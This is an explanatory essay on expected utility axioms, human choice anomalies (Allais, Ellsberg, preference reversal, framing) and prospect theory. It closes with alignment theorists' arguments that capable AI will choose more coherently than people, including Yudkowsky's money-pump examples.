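# Human choice anomalies and the expectation that advanced AI will be more coherent

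## What does it mean for choices to be coherent?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It rests on a short list of rules about preferences. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have collected choices that break those rules in systematic ways. People reverse their preference between two gambles when a part common to both changes, or between two medical treatments when a doctor describes the same results in deaths instead of survivors. Findings like these led economists to doubt the theory as a description of behaviour. Much writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) treats the same patterns as flaws that a capable enough machine will lose. Whether a more capable AI will break the rules less than people do depends partly on what the rules are and partly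 on what "coherent" means. Writers use that word for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

### Gambles and utilities

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Utility is a number for how much a chooser wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up:

EU(gamble) = p₁·u(outcome₁) + p₂·u(outcome₂) + …

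Suppose a person can choose between a certain $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average. If her utility for money is the square root of the amount, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while the certain $40 has a utility of about 6.3, so she takes the $40. She would take any certain sum above $25, half of the toss's average payoff, and this is coherent as long as she applies the same utilities to every other gamble. A risk-neutral chooser, who always takes the highest expected payoff, would choose the toss. An experimenter who used risk neutrality as the benchmark would count her choice as an error, even though it is consistent with expected utility theory.

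### The four axioms

The square root was an assumption. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do without it. If a chooser's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, called axioms, the utilities can be derived from those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the axioms and the problems each one raises.

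*Completeness* means that the chooser can compare any two options: she prefers one, or she is equally happy with either. With two investment portfolios this is easy. Asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, she may have no view, and many philosophers think rationality does not oblige her to have one. (If "preference" only means what she picks, completeness comes free, since she has to pick something.)

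*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar when she cannot taste a difference. So she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she has a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one and three, so she prefers three to one. These preferences expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together are certain to leave her worse off.

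*Continuity* requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is as attractive to a person as the middling one. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but they accept the small risk of being killed by a car when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

*Independence* is the axiom that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. If they prefer tea to coffee, they should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because the water is common to both. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked this axiom in the 1950s with a pair of choices in which many people violate it and see nothing wrong with doing so.

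Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. They measure how the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok compares with the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff, but not how much the traveller would enjoy any of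 the trips in absolute terms or whether she would enjoy them more than someone else.

A chooser who satisfies the theorem's four axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, but she need not calculate anything. The axioms also put almost no limits on what she can prefer, so a person who cares only about collecting bottle caps can satisfy them.

### When nobody supplies the odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the given probabilities in their gambles as objective chances. Many expected utility theorists instead interpret a probability as a person's degree of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. That interpretation is hard to avoid for most real decisions. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they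 apply to that day.

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in 1954. In his framework, a person ranks acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to each way the world might turn out. For example, walking without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. If her preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, Savage's theorem derives from them a utility function and a single set of probabilities, which represent her beliefs. If she would rather win a bottle of wine if it rains than win the same bottle if it doesn't, she thinks rain is more likely than no rain. This inference works only if swapping the wine for another prize wouldn't change which event she prefers to bet on, so Savage makes that an axiom too.

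His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which a person choosing between two acts can ignore any circumstances where both lead to the same outcome. Four bets on tomorrow's weather can serve as an example.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | a book | nothing |
| Bet 2 | a bottle of wine | nothing |
| Bet 3 | a book | a cake |
| Bet 4 | a bottle of wine | a cake |

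Someone who prefers bet 2 to bet 1 must also prefer bet 4 to bet 3. The "no rain" column is the same within each pair, so only the book and the wine can matter. The choices Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds, break this principle.

### Invariance

The axioms depend on an unstated condition, which *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) calls invariance: different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. By extension, so should different methods of asking. Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists assume invariance when they write down the options, instead of stating it as a testable axiom.

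They illustrate this with a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgical patients survive the operation and its aftermath, and the other read that 10 of 100 die. The figures for later periods were also given as survivors to the first group and deaths to the second. Radiation, which kills nobody during treatment, was preferred by 18% of the people who read about survival and by a much higher share of those who read about deaths. The wording affected physicians at least as much as clinic patients.

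This is a more serious problem than a violation of independence or transitivity, because those conditions presuppose that there is a preference between surgery and radiation. If the preference flips with the wording, there isn't one, or at least not one between the treatments themselves. This is why Tversky and Kahneman ranked the conditions by their appeal. Many theorists had already given up independence, some had given up transitivity, and everybody accepted invariance. A theory of rational choice can be weakened to accommodate Allais's choices and still be recognisable as one, but Tversky and Kahneman argued that it could not be weakened to accommodate a preference that depends on whether a doctor reports survival or deaths.

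### Describing, advising, predicting

Economists have used expected utility to describe how people choose, while philosophers mostly use it to work out how a rational person ought to choose. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, separate these two questions and add a practical one: how to help people who would like to be more rational than they are. Evidence that settles one question may have little bearing on another. The choices people make in Allais's problems count heavily against the theory as a description, but they are a much weaker objection to it as a norm, because its defender can answer that people make mistakes.

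Alignment theorists also use the axioms to predict that capable future AI systems will choose as if they maximized expected utility. The axioms could be good advice without this prediction being true, because capable agents may not follow good advice. Training might also make the prediction true even if the axioms are bad advice, by pushing systems towards them for reasons unrelated to rationality.

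Tversky and Kahneman listed the reasons economists gave for treating a theory of ideal choice as a theory of actual people: people pursue their goals effectively when they have incentives and chances to learn, competition weeds out the irrational, and the axioms are so appealing that people probably follow them. Very similar reasons, about competence and selection, now support the forecast that advanced AI will be more coherent. Tversky and Kahneman judged that these reasons failed for people, because departures from the theory were too widespread, too systematic and too basic. The reasons may still hold for machines, because developers can select and retrain them far more aggressively than any market selects people. But their failure for people is some reason to measure how coherent AI systems are, rather than rely on the argument alone.

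### Three things people mean by "coherent"

In the theory's sense, which we call *axiom coherence*, a chooser is coherent when its choices satisfy the axioms and invariance. This concerns how choices fit together, and it is easy to confuse with getting the right answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes marking a decision maker against a key of correct choices from checking whether its choices are consistent by a stated standard. An agent with unusual beliefs or values may repeatedly disagree with the key and still be fully consistent, and an agent that matches the key on one decision may violate the standard elsewhere.

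*Sampling consistency* is a different matter. A language model produces text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A system has sampling consistency when it gives the same answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a related measure by collecting at least 30 answers to most questions and splitting a model's error into two parts:

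error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter.

Because this measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model gets a two-option question right 999 times in 1,000. Its answers hardly vary, yet about 99.9% of its squared error is variance, so it scores as almost maximally incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this point and adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent, as would a rock. A member of the "Hot Mess" team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured and suggested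 "cross-sample error-consistency". That seems right. The measure is still useful under the narrower name, but it doesn't bear directly on whether a system obeys the axioms.

People who worry about a runaway AI mostly have *sustained pursuit* in mind, meaning a system whose actions keep serving one goal over a long task. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher who later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, used "supercoherent" in a blog post for an AI with far more of this than any human or human institution. He asked volunteers, who were scientists or doctoral students familiar with machine learning, to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by coherence. He worded the question in several ways at once, asking whether the entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, whether it fit a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the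 entity was from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. The first wording is close to axiom coherence and the last is closer to sustained pursuit. The raters broadly agreed when they ranked the same list by intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and he suspected that they had read the question differently.

A model can have one of the three without the others. Imagine a model that always picks whichever option comes first in the prompt. It picks A every time it is offered "A or B", so its sampling consistency is perfect. But it switches to B when the prompt says "B or A", which violates invariance because order alone determines its choice. It also pursues no goal.

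A model could have one stable utility function but noisy output. Helzner represents such a chooser with a softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). Here α measures how reliably the chooser acts on its own valuations. At 0 it picks at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always taking the best option. With two options worth 0.6 and 0.5 and an α of 10, it takes the better one about 73% of the time. The choices it makes most often satisfy every axiom, but if it is asked the same question twice, there is a fair chance it will give different answers. If a task needs ten such choices in a row to go right, with no chance to correct a mistake, it succeeds about 4% of the time. Its underlying preferences are coherent, but its sampling consistency and sustained pursuit are both poor.

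The opposite case is a coding agent that reliably finishes a large repair over several hours, taking a different route on each run. Partway through, it has to choose between moving a database now and making a slow backup first. If the instructions describe the move as preserving the records of 90 users in 100, it goes ahead. If they describe the move as destroying the records of 10 users in 100, it makes the backup, though it finishes the repair either way.

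## Which human choices contradict expected utility?

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais asked leading supporters of expected utility theory some questions about gambles. Most of them, including Leonard Savage, who was then finishing his own axioms, gave a pair of answers that no expected utility maximizer can give. Psychologists and economists later found more patterns of this kind. One violates the independence axiom, as Allais's does, and the others are hard to reconcile with other parts of the theory.

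### Allais's lottery

Mongin's *The Allais paradox* gives the original options in millions of old French francs. They are easiest to picture as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and a single draw.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Option A is a certain 100 million. B has a much higher average payoff (139 million) but a 1% chance of paying nothing. C offers an 11% chance of 100 million, and D offers a 10% chance of 500 million. People commonly choose A over B and D over C. Allais later sent his questionnaire to colleagues and students, and about 65% of them answered this way, according to the economist Bertrand Munier, as quoted on the blog Conversable Economist.

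Each choice looks reasonable. To see that they conflict, write out what each one implies about a person's utilities. Choosing A over B means

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

Subtract 0.89·u(100) from both sides:

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

Choosing D over C means

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

Subtract 0.89·u(0) from both sides:

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

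This reverses the inequality from the choice of A, so no utility numbers can satisfy both, however cautious or greedy the person is.

The table shows why economists blame independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D, so someone who ignores what two options have in common must choose either A and C or B and D. Mongin points out that moving from the odds to independence also requires assuming that people treat a gamble whose prize is another gamble the same as a single gamble with the same overall odds. A defender of independence could blame that assumption instead, but people's choices would still contradict expected utility, because the algebra above applies the formula directly to the four options.

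The effect also appears with sums much smaller than 100 million francs. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used stakes in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family earned about 3,000 a month. They asked 72 respondents to choose between a certain 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain 2,400. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. This time 83% took the chance of 2,500, and 61% of respondents made both majority choices.

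The pattern also appears among professionals, and when nobody states the odds. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day's close. One option paid a certain $25,000. The other paid nothing if the index rose by 30 to 35 points, $75,000 if it rose by more, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) chose the certain $25,000. When both options were changed to pay nothing unless the index rose by at least 30 points, 77% preferred the one with the $75,000 prize. The 53% of managers who made both choices violated Savage's sure-thing principle. So did 46% of 98 Stanford students who were offered similar bets on a football game for smaller amounts. One student in ten played a bet for real money.

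Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2021), as summarised by Conversable Economist, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais paradox a fragile finding. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents the gambles as lists of probabilities. When the risky gambles split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes, the pattern tends to reverse. This weakens the idea that people have a fixed taste for certainty, but it does much less to support expected utility theory, because the reverse pattern (B and C) also violates independence.

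### The common-ratio effect

Kahneman and Tversky's other test of independence scales the odds down instead of taking out a shared outcome. They gave 95 people both of these problems:

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| High odds | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Low odds | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The low-odds problem is the high-odds problem with every chance of winning divided by four. This is the same as adding a preliminary draw that gives you a one-in-four chance of receiving the option you picked. Under the independence axiom, the draw shouldn't change your choice, because losing it leaves you with nothing whichever option you picked.

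Set the utility of nothing at 0. People who choose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 must have u(3,000) greater than 0.8·u(4,000), so 3,000 is worth more than 80% as much to them as 4,000. People who choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 must have 0.20·u(4,000) greater than 0.25·u(3,000). Dividing by 0.25 shows that 3,000 is worth less than 80% as much to them as 4,000. Over half of the respondents contradicted themselves by making both choices.

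### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg studied how people choose when, unlike Allais's respondents, they don't know the odds. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60) | Yellow (0–60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
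| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know there are 30 red balls. Most would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, because they know there are 60 black and yellow balls in total. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds.

Suppose a person has some probability in mind for each colour. If she prefers red to black, then P(red) > P(black), since the prize is the same. If she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and yellow cancels to leave P(black) > P(red). No set of probabilities fits both preferences, and the argument doesn't depend on the utility of $100. This is a bigger problem for Savage's theory than for von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because Savage claimed that coherent preferences would reveal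 a person's probabilities.

Ellsberg tried the questions on his colleagues, according to the writer George Szpiro, but ran no formal experiment, so he reported no percentages. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people choose this way and do so systematically, acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate.

A rough version of that rule reproduces both choices. Suppose someone's best guess is that there are 30 black and 30 yellow balls, but to be careful she counts only 20 winning balls whenever a bet depends on just one of those colours. She counts 30 winning balls for red and 20 for black, so she bets on red. She counts 50 for red or yellow and a guaranteed 60 for black or yellow, so she bets on black or yellow. She applies the same simple policy to every bet, but it violates Savage's axioms.

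People don't always avoid unknown odds. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper cites work in which people often preferred betting on an event in a field they knew well to betting on a matched game of chance, even though the event's probability was vaguer.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People also give different answers depending on whether they choose between two gambles or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair was:

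- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- a big-prize bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

Subjects first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each.

Suppose a subject chooses the safe bet over the big-prize bet, but asks $4 for the safe bet and $6 for the big-prize bet. If these prices measure what the bets are worth to her, she is as happy with the safe bet as with $4, and as happy with the big-prize bet as with $6. Since she prefers $6 to $4, she should prefer the big-prize bet. Either her preferences go in a circle, or choosing and pricing do not measure the same preference.

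In the first experiment, which used imaginary payoffs, 127 of 173 male undergraduates (73%) asked more for the big-prize bet every time they chose the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the big-prize bet and asking more for the safe one, was rare. The figures below come from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic reported for their three experiments.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the other higher | Chose the big-prize bet, then priced the other higher |
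|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary payoffs | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary payoffs | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real payoffs | 56% | 11% |

Careless subjects would reverse in both directions about equally often, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap between the columns. Indifference doesn't explain it either. Subjects in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and their ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the others.

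The real-payoff experiment had only 14 subjects, but Lichtenstein and Slovic ran it carefully. Each subject made every choice three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the final, binding one. Subjects also stated a price for each bet, and a roulette wheel generated a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the subject's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise the subject played the bet. Under this rule, a subject does best by stating exactly what the bet is worth to him, as the instructions explained. The subjects still reversed in more than half of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

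Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for the big-prize bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, gave some direct support for this explanation. Raising the big prize relative to the small one made more people price the big-prize bet higher, but it had almost no effect on which bet they chose. Changes in the possible loss affected the choices but not the prices.

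Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work with casino patrons in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the reversals occurred again, including for bets that lose money on average.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen ways to explain the effect away, including weak incentives, confusion, indifference, and the possibility that subjects expected the experimenters to deceive them because they were psychologists. Their experiments controlled for many of these, and some subjects played for real money. The reversals still occurred, and they were no rarer among the subjects with money at stake.

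Since then, other researchers have mostly argued about the cause. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that neither broken transitivity nor broken independence could account for it. They attributed it mainly to a failure of invariance, in particular the overpricing of bets with a small chance of a large prize. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent in 1996.

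In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) assembled 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations, and 424 newer ones that collected both from the same people. In roughly 70–80% of these experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had found. The team argues that noisy answers from people with stable preferences could produce many of these gaps. In the newer data, which allow a sharper test, they still found instability in about 80% of the groups of experiments they analysed, but it ran in the usual direction only about half the time. If that holds up, it casts more doubt on the one-sidedness of preference reversal than on its existence.

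### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Two groups read differently worded descriptions of the same two programmes.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
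| "Die" wording (155 people) | 400 people will die | 22% |
| | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both halves of the table. The risky programme is also the same in both. Any utility function over the number of survivors, however cautious, therefore ranks the two programmes the same way under both wordings. Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular person contradicted expected utility. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have changed their answer with the wording.

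One objection is that the two wordings might not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", with the fate of the other 400 left open. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people do read the numbers this way, and that the framing effect vanished in his experiments when he made clear that the numbers were exact. This is a good reason not to treat the disease problem as proof that people respond to changes in wording alone. The objection is harder to apply to the lung cancer study, where the survival and mortality figures covered all the patients and the wording still swayed physicians.

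The basic result replicates. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) reran the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original.

### How prospect theory accounts for the choices

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, not how they ought to. In the theory, a person first forms a picture of the options, including a reference point (often what she has now) that separates gains from losses. She then values each option much as in expected utility theory, except that a value function *v* applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth, and a weighting function *w* replaces each probability with a decision weight.

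The value function flattens out as amounts grow in either direction, so the difference between $100 and $200 matters more than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function exaggerates small probabilities and plays down moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman gave formulas for both in 1992 and fitted them to the choices of 25 graduate students. With the median values, they are:

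v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

For losses the weighting formula is the same with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The figure of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts a bit more than twice as much as winning $100 pleases. For gains the weights come out as follows:

| Probability | 1% | 20% | 25% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
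| Decision weight | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1 |

The drop from 100% to 99% costs 0.09 of weight, about ten times as much as a drop from 11% to 10%.

This is enough to work through the common-ratio problem. The value of 3,000 is 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148, and the value of 4,000 is about 1,478. With high odds:

- 3,000 for certain: 1 × 1,148 = 1,148
- 80% chance of 4,000: 0.607 × 1,478 ≈ 898

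With low odds:

- 25% chance of 3,000: 0.291 × 1,148 ≈ 334
- 20% chance of 4,000: 0.261 × 1,478 ≈ 386

The formula assigns a higher value to the certain 3,000 than to the 80% chance of 4,000, and a higher value to the 20% chance of 4,000 than to the 25% chance of 3,000, which matches what most people chose. Under expected utility, going from 100% to 80% and going from 25% to 20% both multiply an option's worth by 0.8. With decision weights, going from 100% to 80% multiplies it by 0.61, and going from 25% to 20% multiplies it by 0.90. On this value function, 3,000 is worth about 78% as much as 4,000, so the larger prize is the worse option when the multiplier is 0.61 and the better one when it is 0.90.

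The same functions give the majority choices in the disease problem, though this is only an illustration because Tversky and Kahneman fitted them to choices about money. In the "saved" wording, people see gains. The value function makes saving 200 people worth 38% as much as saving 600, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 gets a weight of only 0.34, so the certain programme is valued more highly. In the "die" wording, people see losses. The value function makes 400 deaths 70% as bad as 600, while a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths gets a weight of 0.56, so the gamble looks better.

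The 1979 version had a flaw: it weighted each probability separately, so the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Take a gamble with ten equally likely prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99. Under the formula above, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86 and the gamble comes out far better than a certain $100, even though every prize is less than $100. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people throw out obviously worse options before valuing any.

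The 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, uses a better solution that the economist John Quiggin had published ten years earlier. It ranks the outcomes and applies the weighting function *w* to the chance of getting *at least* a given prize. The weight on each prize is then the difference between two neighbouring values of *w*. For gains, the weights always add up to 1.

In Allais's option B, for example, the 500 million gets w(0.10) = 0.186 and the 100 million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.725. With these weights, prospect theory can accommodate Allais's pattern for anyone who values 500 million between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as 100 million. Expected utility allows no such range, because choosing A over B requires a ratio below 1.1 and choosing D over C requires one above 1.1. However, the fitted value function gives a ratio of 4.1, so it predicts that people will choose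 B. The function works for the modest prizes the students considered, but it evidently doesn't flatten fast enough for prizes as large as Allais's, so the same parameters don't fit both.

The cumulative version can also represent Ellsberg's choices, because it puts weights on events directly and the weights needn't add up like probabilities. Black can have a lower weight than red even though black-or-yellow has a higher weight than red-or-yellow.

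*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums adjusted to local currencies. The original results held for 94% of the items, though the effects were often weaker. Unlike in the 1979 study, every participant answered every question. The payoffs were still hypothetical, which is one of the conditions that Blavatskyy and his co-authors found to make the Allais pattern more likely. However, Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that experiments with real payoffs also confirmed the main violations. These results make it hard to dismiss the patterns as an accident of one student population, but the size of an effect in one experiment does not reliably predict its size in another.

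### How economists responded

People's choices in Allais's lottery contradict the predictions of expected utility theory, so the theory can't be defended there by arguing that only its predictions matter. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of that argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and a theory that assumes he knows them will predict his shots well. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that shoppers don't multiply utilities by probabilities.

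According to Mongin, economists treated the Allais paradox as a curiosity for about twenty-five years, until it became central to decision theory in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By then they read it as an experimental refutation of the independence axiom, whereas Allais had meant it to show that the choices he described were rational and the axiom was wrong. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman reported general agreement that expected utility theory did not adequately describe how individuals choose.

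Many still kept expected utility as a standard. In their paper on framing and rational choice, Tversky and Kahneman argued that the theory's conditions are essential to any account of how people should choose but false as a description of how they do, so no single theory could serve both purposes.

Other researchers looked for models that describe choice better. Besides prospect theory, they developed rank-dependent utility, which weights probabilities cumulatively but has no reference point, and several more general formulas that drop independence. Most of these models still assign each gamble a single value, which implies that a person should set a higher price on the gamble she would choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that preference reversal counts against models of this kind as well. Framing is harder still to capture in a formula. Prospect theory allows for it in the stage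 where a person forms her picture of the options, but Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that nobody had a formal theory of how that stage works.

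## Why do alignment theorists expect capable AI to be more coherent than people?

Many economists responded to the anomalies by looking for a formula that fits people better. Two early writers on AI alignment, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepted that expected utility theory describes people badly but argued that it would describe a capable enough machine well. They reasoned that breaking the theory's axioms leads to losses, and that such a machine could find and remove its violations. Yudkowsky treated the choices that Allais and later psychologists had recorded as examples of error.

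### The penny switch

In January 2008 Yudkowsky published three blog posts about Allais's problem on consecutive days. The first, Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008), changes the sums to make the arithmetic easier:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Problem 2 | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

Most people choose A in problem 1 and B in problem 2. Problem 2 is the same as a 34% chance of playing problem 1 (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33). This is therefore strictly the common-ratio pattern rather than Allais's own, but it contradicts expected utility theory in the same way.

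Yudkowsky then describes a game that turns the contradiction into a loss. A switch has two settings, A and B, and starts at A. At noon the host rolls a 100-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise the host checks the switch at 12:05. If it is at A, he pays $24,000. If it is at B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless the die shows 34.

Suppose the player has the common preferences and will pay a penny to act on each of them.

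1. Before noon, setting A gives her a 34% chance of $24,000 and setting B gives her a 33% chance of $27,000. This is problem 2, where she prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. The die shows 12, so the game continues.
3. Setting A now gives her $24,000 for certain, and setting B gives her a 33/34 chance of $27,000. This is problem 1, where she prefers A, so she pays a penny to move the switch back.

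The switch is back where it started, and she has paid two cents. If the die had shown more than 34, she would have paid one cent and won nothing. If she had left the switch alone, she would have received the same prize on every roll without paying. Someone who prefers A in both problems never touches the switch, and someone who prefers B in both pays one cent to move it once and gets the option she wanted.

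As a commenter on the second post noted, the pump works only once because the host would have to take the certainty away again to restart it. A pump built on preference reversals can run for as long as the person keeps accepting the trades. *Zut Allais!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes an interview with a Las Vegas gambler who preferred bet B to bet A but put a higher price on A. The experimenter talked him through buying A for 550 points, swapping it for B, and selling B back for 401. After one round, the gambler was 149 points down and owned neither bet.

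Some readers thought Yudkowsky was telling them not to take the certain $24,000. Yudkowsky's *Allais Malaise* (2008) explains that only the combination of choices is a mistake. Someone who needs $24,000 for a life-saving operation should choose A both times, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should choose B both times. In either problem, A is better if

u($24,000) − u($0) > 33 × (u($27,000) − u($24,000))

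and a person's answer to that can't depend on which problem she is looking at. Yudkowsky suggests using the logarithm of total wealth as the utility, and says that someone whose wealth would double with $24,000 should choose A. His own assumption gives the opposite answer. For a person who already has $24,000, the left side is about 0.7 and the right side about 2.0, so she should choose B. Only someone with less than about $550 should choose A. The slip doesn't affect his main argument, which only requires her to answer the same way twice.

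Other readers replied that certainty has a value of its own. Yudkowsky answered that utilities belong to outcomes, and a probability isn't an outcome. He grants that a feeling of reassurance is an outcome, and that people who care most about the feeling can pay for it. But he asks whether they would give up one life to move the switch and another to move it back if 24,000 lives were at stake instead of $24,000.

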